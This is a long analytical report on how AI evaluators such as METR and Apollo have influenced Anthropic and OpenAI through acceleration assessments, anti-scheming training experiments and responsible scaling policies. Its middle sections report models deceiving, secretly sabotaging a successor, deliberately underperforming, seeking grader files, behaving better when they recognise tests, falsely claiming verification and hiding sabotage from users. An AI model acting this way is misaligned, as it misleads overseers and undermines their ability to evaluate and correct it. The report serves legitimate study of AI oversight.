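Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. They may not contradict the lower estimate, though, because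 a researcher who writes an experiment's code twelve times faster may still have to wait just as long for the experiment to run.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. An evaluator with less access or time might have published one of the earlier views.

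In its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR also explained how its estimate could be too low or too high. Some growth rates had risen recently, so 1.9 might already be too low. But Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also favors tasks whose answers are easy to check. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary very critical of Anthropic, a programmer who uses Claude daily complained that several new models had worked worse for him while Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising fastest. His experience doesn't refute METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks and leaves out much ordinary work.

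### What the public could check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

This probably weakened the report as a source of pressure. A legislator can quote METR's conclusion that progress has roughly doubled, but can't ask Anthropic about the particular results that convinced METR, and other researchers can't check those results for mistakes. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence, and outsiders have little basis for judging who was right.

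The report nevertheless gave the public a good deal of new information, including that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR also stated that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted. Anthropic chose to allow these disclosures, and McCandlish, a co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, praised METR for giving the public an independent view. This added disclosure is the clearest change that followed from any of the three investigations.

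McCandlish wrote on November 5, in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic would publish its promised analysis of where it stood against its policy "in the coming weeks." It is unclear whether Anthropic has done so. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press mentioned the analysis when they covered an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 25 days later. If Anthropic has not published it, the public has outside opinions on whether the company has crossed its threshold, but no up-to-date answer from the company.

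### The delay in the share prospectus

Amodei announced in his November 30 essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits what people intend.

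The Associated Press story, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentioned METR's findings a few paragraphs after reporting the delay. A reader could easily conclude that METR had found a dangerous acceleration and that Anthropic had delayed the training in response.

The Tech Trenches commentator pointed out that the delay was not new. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its share prospectus, saying it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the filing date as October 26. NDTV's syndicated story on the filing described the same passage, from the risk factors section. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gave a matching account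 on November 19, the day the shares began trading.

The two accounts probably describe the same delay. Both concern a new frontier model and give protection of the weights as a reason, and six weeks is consistent with "more than a month". If the delay in the prospectus had already lasted more than a month by October 26, pretraining would have been due to start in September, which doesn't fit Amodei's planned start in November. More likely, Anthropic had decided by late October to postpone a run that was about to begin, and Amodei announced that decision to a wider audience in November.

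| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | METR criticizes Anthropic for overlooking acceleration short of full automation |
| August 12 | METR begins its assessment at Anthropic |
| Mid-August | Anthropic privately estimates that AI has sped up its research by just under two times |
| September 12 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| October 26 | Anthropic discloses the pretraining delay in its prospectus |
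| October 29 | METR finishes its assessment |
| November 5 | METR publishes its findings |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the delay again, with a new 14-day rule |

Anthropic disclosed the delay ten days before METR published, so publication did not cause it. But by then METR had been working inside the company for almost eleven weeks.

### Whether METR influenced the delay in private

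The best argument that METR's work influenced Anthropic's decision starts from Anthropic's plan to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research. A finding that the pace had roughly doubled would make better security urgent, and security was the reason Anthropic gave in the prospectus. METR's work could have had this effect even if METR didn't recommend a delay or mention theft.

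METR (2026) had already raised the subject of acceleration in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. From August, METR talked frequently with the two researchers measuring that acceleration. The researchers spent considerable time collecting and analyzing data for METR, and may have passed on what they learned to the people planning the next training run.

However, Anthropic seems to have reached much the same conclusion first, and on the main question METR appears to have learned more from Anthropic than the reverse. In a private report in August, at about the time METR was starting work, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had set up the assessment because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, METR's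 team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

An outside estimate that agrees with the company's own might still reassure a director who suspects that the company's researchers are exaggerating, or help staff who have already been arguing for a delay. But the estimate is unlikely to have been the deciding reason here, because Anthropic had other good reasons to protect its weights. A thief who copied them would get the results of a very expensive training run, so even a company that cared only about profit would want to prevent the theft.

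Amodei's own views are another possible cause of the pretraining delay. He had publicly called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still collecting evidence. The prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had accessed live outside systems during testing, after an error left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic responded by suspending some of its cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments, but Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it.

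The Tech Trenches commentator doubts the importance of the delay for a different reason. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. He accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. Anthropic mentioned the delay in the prospectus to warn investors that safety measures could slow it down and cost it revenue. In the essay, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

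Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because they could have read about it in October. The commentator also noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### The fourteen-day wait

METR more plausibly influenced the other measure in Amodei's essay. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei called the rule experimental and a small first step toward a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

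The accounts of the October prospectus don't mention this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz read the full document and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought that using AI to build better AI was the company's core business plan. If he read it correctly, Anthropic became more willing to act alone during a five-week period in which METR also published its findings.

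The rule also addresses METR's conclusion that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own models in research. Anthropic then restricted that use, though only briefly. Improving the security around a model's weights, by comparison, does not slow research.

It is still only a coincident change. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press reported that Amodei credited METR with the idea. Anthropic had been publishing its own figures on how much of its research Claude leads, so it could identify the source of the acceleration without METR. It had also completed its share sale by November 30, and may have felt freer to announce a restriction that investors might dislike. Mowshowitz's reading of a legal document does not establish what Anthropic was planning at the time. The rule may have been under discussion in October but not ready to disclose.

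The rule may not slow Anthropic much. Suppose the company finishes a new model every 60 days, and that the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, while the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast. During the 14-day wait, staff would keep using the previous model. Over the 60 days, they would average about 1.95 times the speed without AI, a loss of a little over 2%. The loss would be greater if each new model improved much more on the last.

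The two-week wait might be more valuable as time for testing. METR has argued since 2025 that models can do harm inside a company before release. A short wait gives staff or outsiders a chance to examine a new model before it starts work on its successor. The exemptions make this benefit less certain, because the model could do safety research from the first day, with access to some of the same internal systems.

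The commentator objected that Amodei had not said who would check whether Anthropic kept to the 14 days, and that the company would decide which research counts as safety work. Both objections are reasonable, since outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic follows the rule. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They could check the rule fairly easily if Anthropic let them see when each model finished training and which projects then used it.

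## Joint experiments on reducing deceptive behaviour

Evaluators sometimes help developers look for remedies as well as report problems. In the best-documented case, Apollo and OpenAI tried to train deceptive behavior out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and published the results in September 2025. No release depended on the outcome. If the work influenced OpenAI, it was by giving the company a training method, new tests or a better understanding of its models.

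According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company did most of the model training, while Apollo built training environments and led the evaluations and analysis. OpenAI also let Apollo read the models' hidden chains of thought. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, said this access lasted about six months.

### Training on written principles

Apollo did not think current models were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming, so the researchers measured a simpler behavior, covert actions, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". A model commits a covert action if it lies about having finished a job, secretly breaks a rule or fails a test on purpose, but not if it makes an honest mistake.

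The researchers wrote nine short principles for the models to follow. The first bans covert actions and strategic deception. Others require models to treat doubtful cases as violations, to share their reasoning with people, and to refuse a task and alert someone if they can't do it openly. The last principle disallows excuses such as serving a greater good.

To teach these principles, they used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason from a written policy before it acts. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* notes that OpenAI was already using this technique. Applying it to scheming was new.

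*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the training tasks. In the main kind, the model can finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response is to stop and tell someone. In an invented example, the model might have to file a report today that a manager must sign first, but no manager is available. A model trained only on such tasks could score perfectly by refusing everything, so the researchers added near-identical tasks that it could complete honestly. In the example, a manager would be available to sign.

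The training had two stages. First, the researchers ran the model on the tasks with the principles in its instructions, and kept only the runs in which it acted openly and cited the principles in its reasoning. They trained the model to reproduce those runs without the principles in its instructions, so that it would learn to recall them. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model only for its actions, not its reasoning, to avoid teaching it to hide its intentions.

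Hobbhahn acknowledged, though, that the first stage selected for the right kind of reasoning. This slightly weakens the later analysis, because the researchers relied on the trained models' reasoning to judge why those models behaved well.

### A thirtyfold reduction, with exceptions

A model that behaves well on its training tasks may behave well only on those tasks. The researchers therefore tested o3 and o4-mini on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 environments in total. The evaluations covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating, in settings from software engineering to office work. Different researchers had built them independently of the training environments.

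The table gives the main results from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and from OpenAI.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Samples in which o3 wrote about being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Samples in which o4-mini wrote about being evaluated | 0.9% | 5.5% |
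| Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models. The counts are conservative because six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case and kept only those in which the model clearly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn thought a looser standard might roughly double all the rates, which would leave the proportional reduction about the same.

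In the remaining cases, the model sometimes did not mention the principles and sometimes cited them but lied anyway. In very rare cases it invented a principle. Hobbhahn gave the example of a model reasoning that the first principle told it to lie.

Deception fell by only half in realistic conversations, compared with thirtyfold in the artificial scenarios. OpenAI warned that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it didn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. But the realistic conversations are much closer to how customers use a model, which suggests that a company adopting the method should expect a benefit much smaller than thirtyfold.

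The researchers also tried the training on a model that already had a bad goal. They first taught o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5" and then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, and when the model still tried to sabotage GPT-5, it tended to do so openly. In one case it announced its plan and afterwards emailed people about what it had done. With more effort, the researchers could still find cases of secret sabotage. They also hadn't taught the model to resist the anti-scheming training, although a real schemer might resist it.

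To test whether the improvement would last, the researchers then trained o4-mini on coding, using more than 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. But the model cited the principles less often, in 65.8% of cases rather than 81.5%, and began to treat them more as suggestions than as rules.

### Did the models improve or recognize the tests?

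After the anti-scheming training, both models mentioned being evaluated more often, so evaluation awareness may explain some of the apparent improvement.

The published figures put a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be due to the models recognising that they were being evaluated. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if this recognition was the only reason it avoided covert actions in all of those samples, it would explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, so most of o3's improvement must have another cause. For o4-mini, it could explain up to 5.5 points of an 8.4-point fall, which is most of the improvement.

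This calculation covers only awareness that the models put into words, so it would miss any case where a model recognized a test without writing about it. The researchers also counted strictly. They included statements like "this is a test of my alignment" but not statements that the situation might be a simulation.

To learn whether awareness of being tested changes o3's behavior, the researchers edited the model's reasoning. Simply comparing samples that mentioned a test with samples that didn't could have misled them, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones that most tempt the model to act covertly. They took samples in which o3 had written about being tested, removed those remarks and had the model continue from there, repeating this until no trace of awareness was left. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that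 had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18% (Hobbhahn gave these figures in his talk).

Awareness of being tested makes o3 behave better, by a quarter to a half in these samples. It doesn't make o3 fully honest, and Hobbhahn wasn't sure why. A test like this will therefore understate how often the model deceives people when it doesn't suspect a test, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction after anti-scheming training was real.

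### Awareness also grows without safety training

The study also found that evaluation awareness rose during training unrelated to the anti-scheming work. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had used to make a model more capable, with no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

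*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed this up and was also joint work, as Schoen works at Apollo and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. In the version of the post OpenAI published, they report that metagaming increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games over the course of capabilities training. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run from the 2025 study was part of training o3, before any safety training.

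That makes the low figure for the released o3 harder to interpret. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of samples, compared with 20.6% at the late checkpoint. If the two sets of tests were comparable, later training removed most of these mentions but may not have removed the model's awareness of being evaluated.

Hobbhahn suspected that some of OpenAI's training tasks had accidentally rewarded cheating. In some tests, the late checkpoint searched for the grader's files before looking at the task. It might have learned this from tasks in which it could access such files. But he also thought awareness of being tested could arise from good tasks, because knowing what a test measures is nearly always useful. He expected more realistic tests to help only until smarter models recognized those as tests too.

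Models that know they are being tested can still perform worse than they do in real use. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. The models often knew they were in a test but guessed wrong about its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

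Apollo saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming the true rate of bad behavior is always higher than the measured rate.

OpenAI has tried to get around the problem by replaying real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next turn. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports almost no metagaming in these replays. They are harder to build for coding agents, because OpenAI has to simulate the tools the agent uses. When a GPT-5.6 model had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

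### What OpenAI took from the work

OpenAI adopted Apollo's tests. It wrote that updated results from the joint project were in the system card for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, six weeks before the study came out. Apollo Research lists 26 evaluations of covert or deceptive actions for that model. OpenAI also included the new scheming tests in a pilot in which AI companies tested each other's models. OpenAI has acknowledged these changes to how it tests its models and what it discloses about them. The effect may be modest, because Apollo had been testing OpenAI's models since GPT-4o and would probably have tested GPT-5 without the joint project.

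The chapter on metagaming in the GPT-5.6 card is another likely effect of the joint work. OpenAI links to the joint post from March in that chapter and reports how often the model reasoned about grading, both in tests and during its own training. By linking to the post, OpenAI comes close to acknowledging that the joint work changed what it discloses. But one of the post's two authors worked at OpenAI, so the company might have added the chapter even without Apollo.

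It is much less clear whether OpenAI has used the anti-scheming training in a product. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI called the training an early method and made no commitment to use it. It also said it had trained GPT-5 to deceive and cheat less, for example by admitting its limits when a task was too large. That work took place around the same time as the joint study, but OpenAI didn't connect the two, so it is at most a coincident change.

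OpenAI doesn't mention anti-scheming training in the GPT-5.6 card's account of how it trained the model, in the chapter on alignment or in the summary of Apollo's tests. The model's behavior also doesn't suggest that such training fully succeeded. In internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue. It continued in only about 1% of runs, but in 76% of those it concealed what it was doing from the user.

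OpenAI suspected that the model's misbehavior came partly from its greater persistence. Under the anti-scheming principles, a model should stop when in doubt, but customers who give an agent a long task want it to keep going. A company might therefore accept that the training works and still decide it makes the product too hesitant. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made this choice.

If the developer did not use the method, it would not necessarily have been ignoring Apollo Research, which concluded that the method, as studied, was not sufficient for future models.

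### Why the experiment can't show adoption

The joint study gives good evidence about the training because the researchers tested the same models before and after it. Companies don't release both versions of a model. Suppose Halden's last model took covert actions in 10% of tests and its new one does so in 2%. Halden may have used anti-scheming training or removed training tasks that rewarded cheating, or the new model may be better at recognizing the tests. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need a description of the training, or a version of the new model trained without anti-scheming training.

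Apollo's later results are just as ambiguous. Apollo has contributed to six OpenAI system cards since the study, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.4, it reported low rates of covert deceptive behavior, comparable to those of the two previous models. That is consistent with OpenAI having adopted the training, but also with it having fixed the problem another way. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The new model may have detected fewer tests, or it may just have written about them less.

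Evaluators may also find it harder to settle such questions from a model's reasoning. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its results on the newer model showed the importance of auditing alignment in ways that go beyond examining the chain of thought. The 2025 study relied on the chain of thought to confirm deception and measure awareness. If Apollo repeated the experiment on a model that revealed less, it might find equally low rates of covert action but have much less reason to believe them.

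Adoption is easy to see when a developer says what it changed. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organizations attack its safeguards for more than a month. It wrote that it had improved the safeguards in response and had dealt with all their findings before the launch. The organizations were testing the product itself, so fixing it was part of the project. The anti-scheming study produced a finding about two research versions of older models, and OpenAI would have had to decide separately to use it.

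### Other joint studies

Few other joint projects from 2025 and 2026 have tested a remedy for deception. OpenAI worked with several universities to measure whether models can disguise their reasoning when told to. Shivam reported in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models in the study could rarely do so. OpenAI then used the same measure on GPT-5.6 Sol. For chains of thought of about 5,000 tokens, the new model succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it was investigating why. The company therefore adopted a measure from joint research within months, although its partners were universities rather than independent evaluators.

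Anthropic is collaborating with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. UK AISI has since used an expanded version on snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release. These evaluations check for sabotage but don't test ways to reduce it.

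Apollo may soon be able to see whether OpenAI uses anything like the anti-scheming training. In late 2026 the two agreed on a pilot in which six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The researchers will study whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their overseers. OpenAI will give them relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. They will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints, so they could compare a model before and after a stage of its training, as the 2025 study did, but on a model that OpenAI intends to release.

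## Evaluators as authors of the companies' safety policies

Companies say little about how they train their models, but they publish their safety frameworks with dates and sometimes credits. These dates and credits show that an evaluator helped design the first framework.

### The original proposal

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on September 26, 2023. By its definition, such a policy specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable.

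One of METR's examples is a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would regularly run tests that give early warning of this ability. If the ability appeared, the developer would need safeguards reliable enough that no user could get such help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the weights. It could not deploy the model, even internally, without those safeguards. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with that ability. Outsiders would need some way to check that the developer was complying.

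METR hoped that tying a pause to test results would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the dangerous abilities never appeared, no developer would have to pause. But the plan depended on tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms, and METR warned that the science of such testing was very new.

METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, to prevent dangerous scaling by others. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

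### What Anthropic borrowed and what it added

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, a week before METR's post, but Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. This is an acknowledged change, and a fairly convincing one, since Anthropic gave up some of the credit for being first.

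The clearest example of a company borrowing from an evaluator concerns autonomous replication, the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals specialized in testing for this ability. Anthropic made early signs of it one of two triggers for its ASL-3 safeguards, with a pass mark of 50% on a set of tasks. Anthropic said it had developed the tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

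Other parts of the policy don't appear in METR's post. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It also planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and set the test threshold about a factor of six below the danger point. A model just under the threshold at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so it would still be short of the danger point.

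Anthropic's staff probably devised much of this, but the documents can't prove it. ARC Evals gave the company what Anthropic called "substantial advice", which isn't public. Comparing the texts shows which details appear in only one of them, but not who first suggested them.

Anthropic's first policy was also stricter than METR's proposal in that it let Anthropic loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version extended this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That brought Anthropic closer to the escape clause METR had suggested.

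### From one framework to twelve

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both, writing that its own policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. Anthropic benefits from this account, but Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research organization GovAI, agree that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If so, some developers adopted METR's idea by way of Anthropic's policy.

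The evidence of METR's influence on OpenAI is much weaker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes the company's own arrangement, in which a Preparedness team forecasts and measures risks and reports to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* thanks "external researchers and industry peers" as a group. METR says it has advised developers on their safety policies, but does not say which developers. METR's *Published company policies* says that METR also offers help to any developer that wants it and has written example drafts.

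Other people were developing similar ideas at the time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper that mentions ARC Evals' plans, discusses how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous model. The British government was interested too. METR's post links to a speech on responsible scaling by Britain's technology secretary, and Anthropic, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed the government's support for the idea.

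At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments to governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks after the summit. A company that wrote one after Seoul may have been following METR, copying Anthropic or keeping its promise to governments, and the framework might read much the same in each case. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks are therefore at most changes that coincided with the evaluators' work.

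The idea also became vaguer as it spread. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. But most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. Such wording leaves the decision for later, whereas METR had proposed that companies decide in advance what they would do.

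### A rule that Anthropic kept

The best evidence that such a policy changed a developer's behavior is the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. METR had helped design the policy that required them, so an evaluator contributed to the safeguards, even though Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of the model doesn't explain them.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Researchers prioritized better filters largely because the policy created pressure for them. Other teams then had to build the filters into products, handle complaints from customers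 whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. The policy gave busy people with different priorities a goal they all knew the company had set.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved so much of Anthropic's attention. He also worries that concentrating on preventing theft of model weights led the company to neglect many smaller security improvements.

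### Rules that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic has changed its policy repeatedly. The table lists some changes that loosened or narrowed a rule, with the reasons Anthropic gave. The reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and, for version 3.0, from its introduction.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Early signs of autonomous replication would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3 | Abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 |
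| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic no longer promised to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The relevant threats didn't depend much on theft by employees |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
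| July 8, 2026 | Steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold for automated research, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement |

The first change removed the trigger that ARC Evals had most clearly influenced, 13 months after Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 under it. Karnofsky writes that some people at the company had thought the standard covered technical staff with authorized access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may therefore have changed the standard partly because it was hard to meet, as well as for the reason given in the changelog.

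Extending the Halden example suggests when a policy like this will hold. Suppose Halden has promised to build a filter before it releases a dangerous model, and to delay the release if the filter isn't ready. Rewriting the promise would cost it $10 million in lost trust. Leaving aside any benefit from the filter itself, Halden would spend $8 million on the filter rather than rewrite the promise, but it would rewrite the promise to avoid a delay costing $30 million.

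Anthropic's record roughly fits this. It built the ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost. Karnofsky thought the next levels would have required security that Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching those levels.

### Version 3.0

Until then, the policy had been "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced this with more modest commitments that Anthropic would keep regardless of what its rivals did, and moved the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic still promises to delay if it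 has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Anthropic gave several reasons: a company that paused alone might lose its influence to less careful rivals, government action had been slow, and no company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

Anthropic's remaining reason for weakening the policy concerned the tests, which were the evaluators' part of the plan. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. METR's earlier warning about immature tests had turned out to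 be right.

Karnofsky adds that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have committed the company to a pause or slowdown, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but his account suggests that a strict rule makes independent testing more important, because the company has more to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold.

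Some readers saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another pointed out that Karnofsky had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of METR's proposal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. That impression was reasonable, because the policy opened with the pledge and put the exception for competitors in a footnote.

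METR's public reaction was restrained. Chris Painter, its policy director, had helped frame the 2023 proposal and read an early draft of version 3.0. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that the company saw a need for "triage mode" in its safety planning, since AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for assessing and reducing risk. Any comments he made on the draft are not public, so METR's effect on the final text is unknown.

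The openness that METR's proposed escape clause called for survives in a new form. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk, partly because its rivals pose similar risks, it must say so in a risk report and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

Evaluators may still have influenced frontier developers most by helping to invent these policies. A pre-release test usually concerns one model, whereas Anthropic's policy shaped the safeguards on a series of models, and some laws now require companies to publish such frameworks. But the influence was strongest where the safeguards weren't too burdensome. The hardest question is what a company should do when its safeguards aren't ready, and the first developer to promise a pause in that case has withdrawn the promise.

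The documents don't show whether Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause because a pause would have been expensive or because it had come to think the rule was unwise, since it would probably have published much the same explanation in either case. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model even though the old pledge no longer required it to, so a policy's wording is an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

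### What the policies promise evaluators

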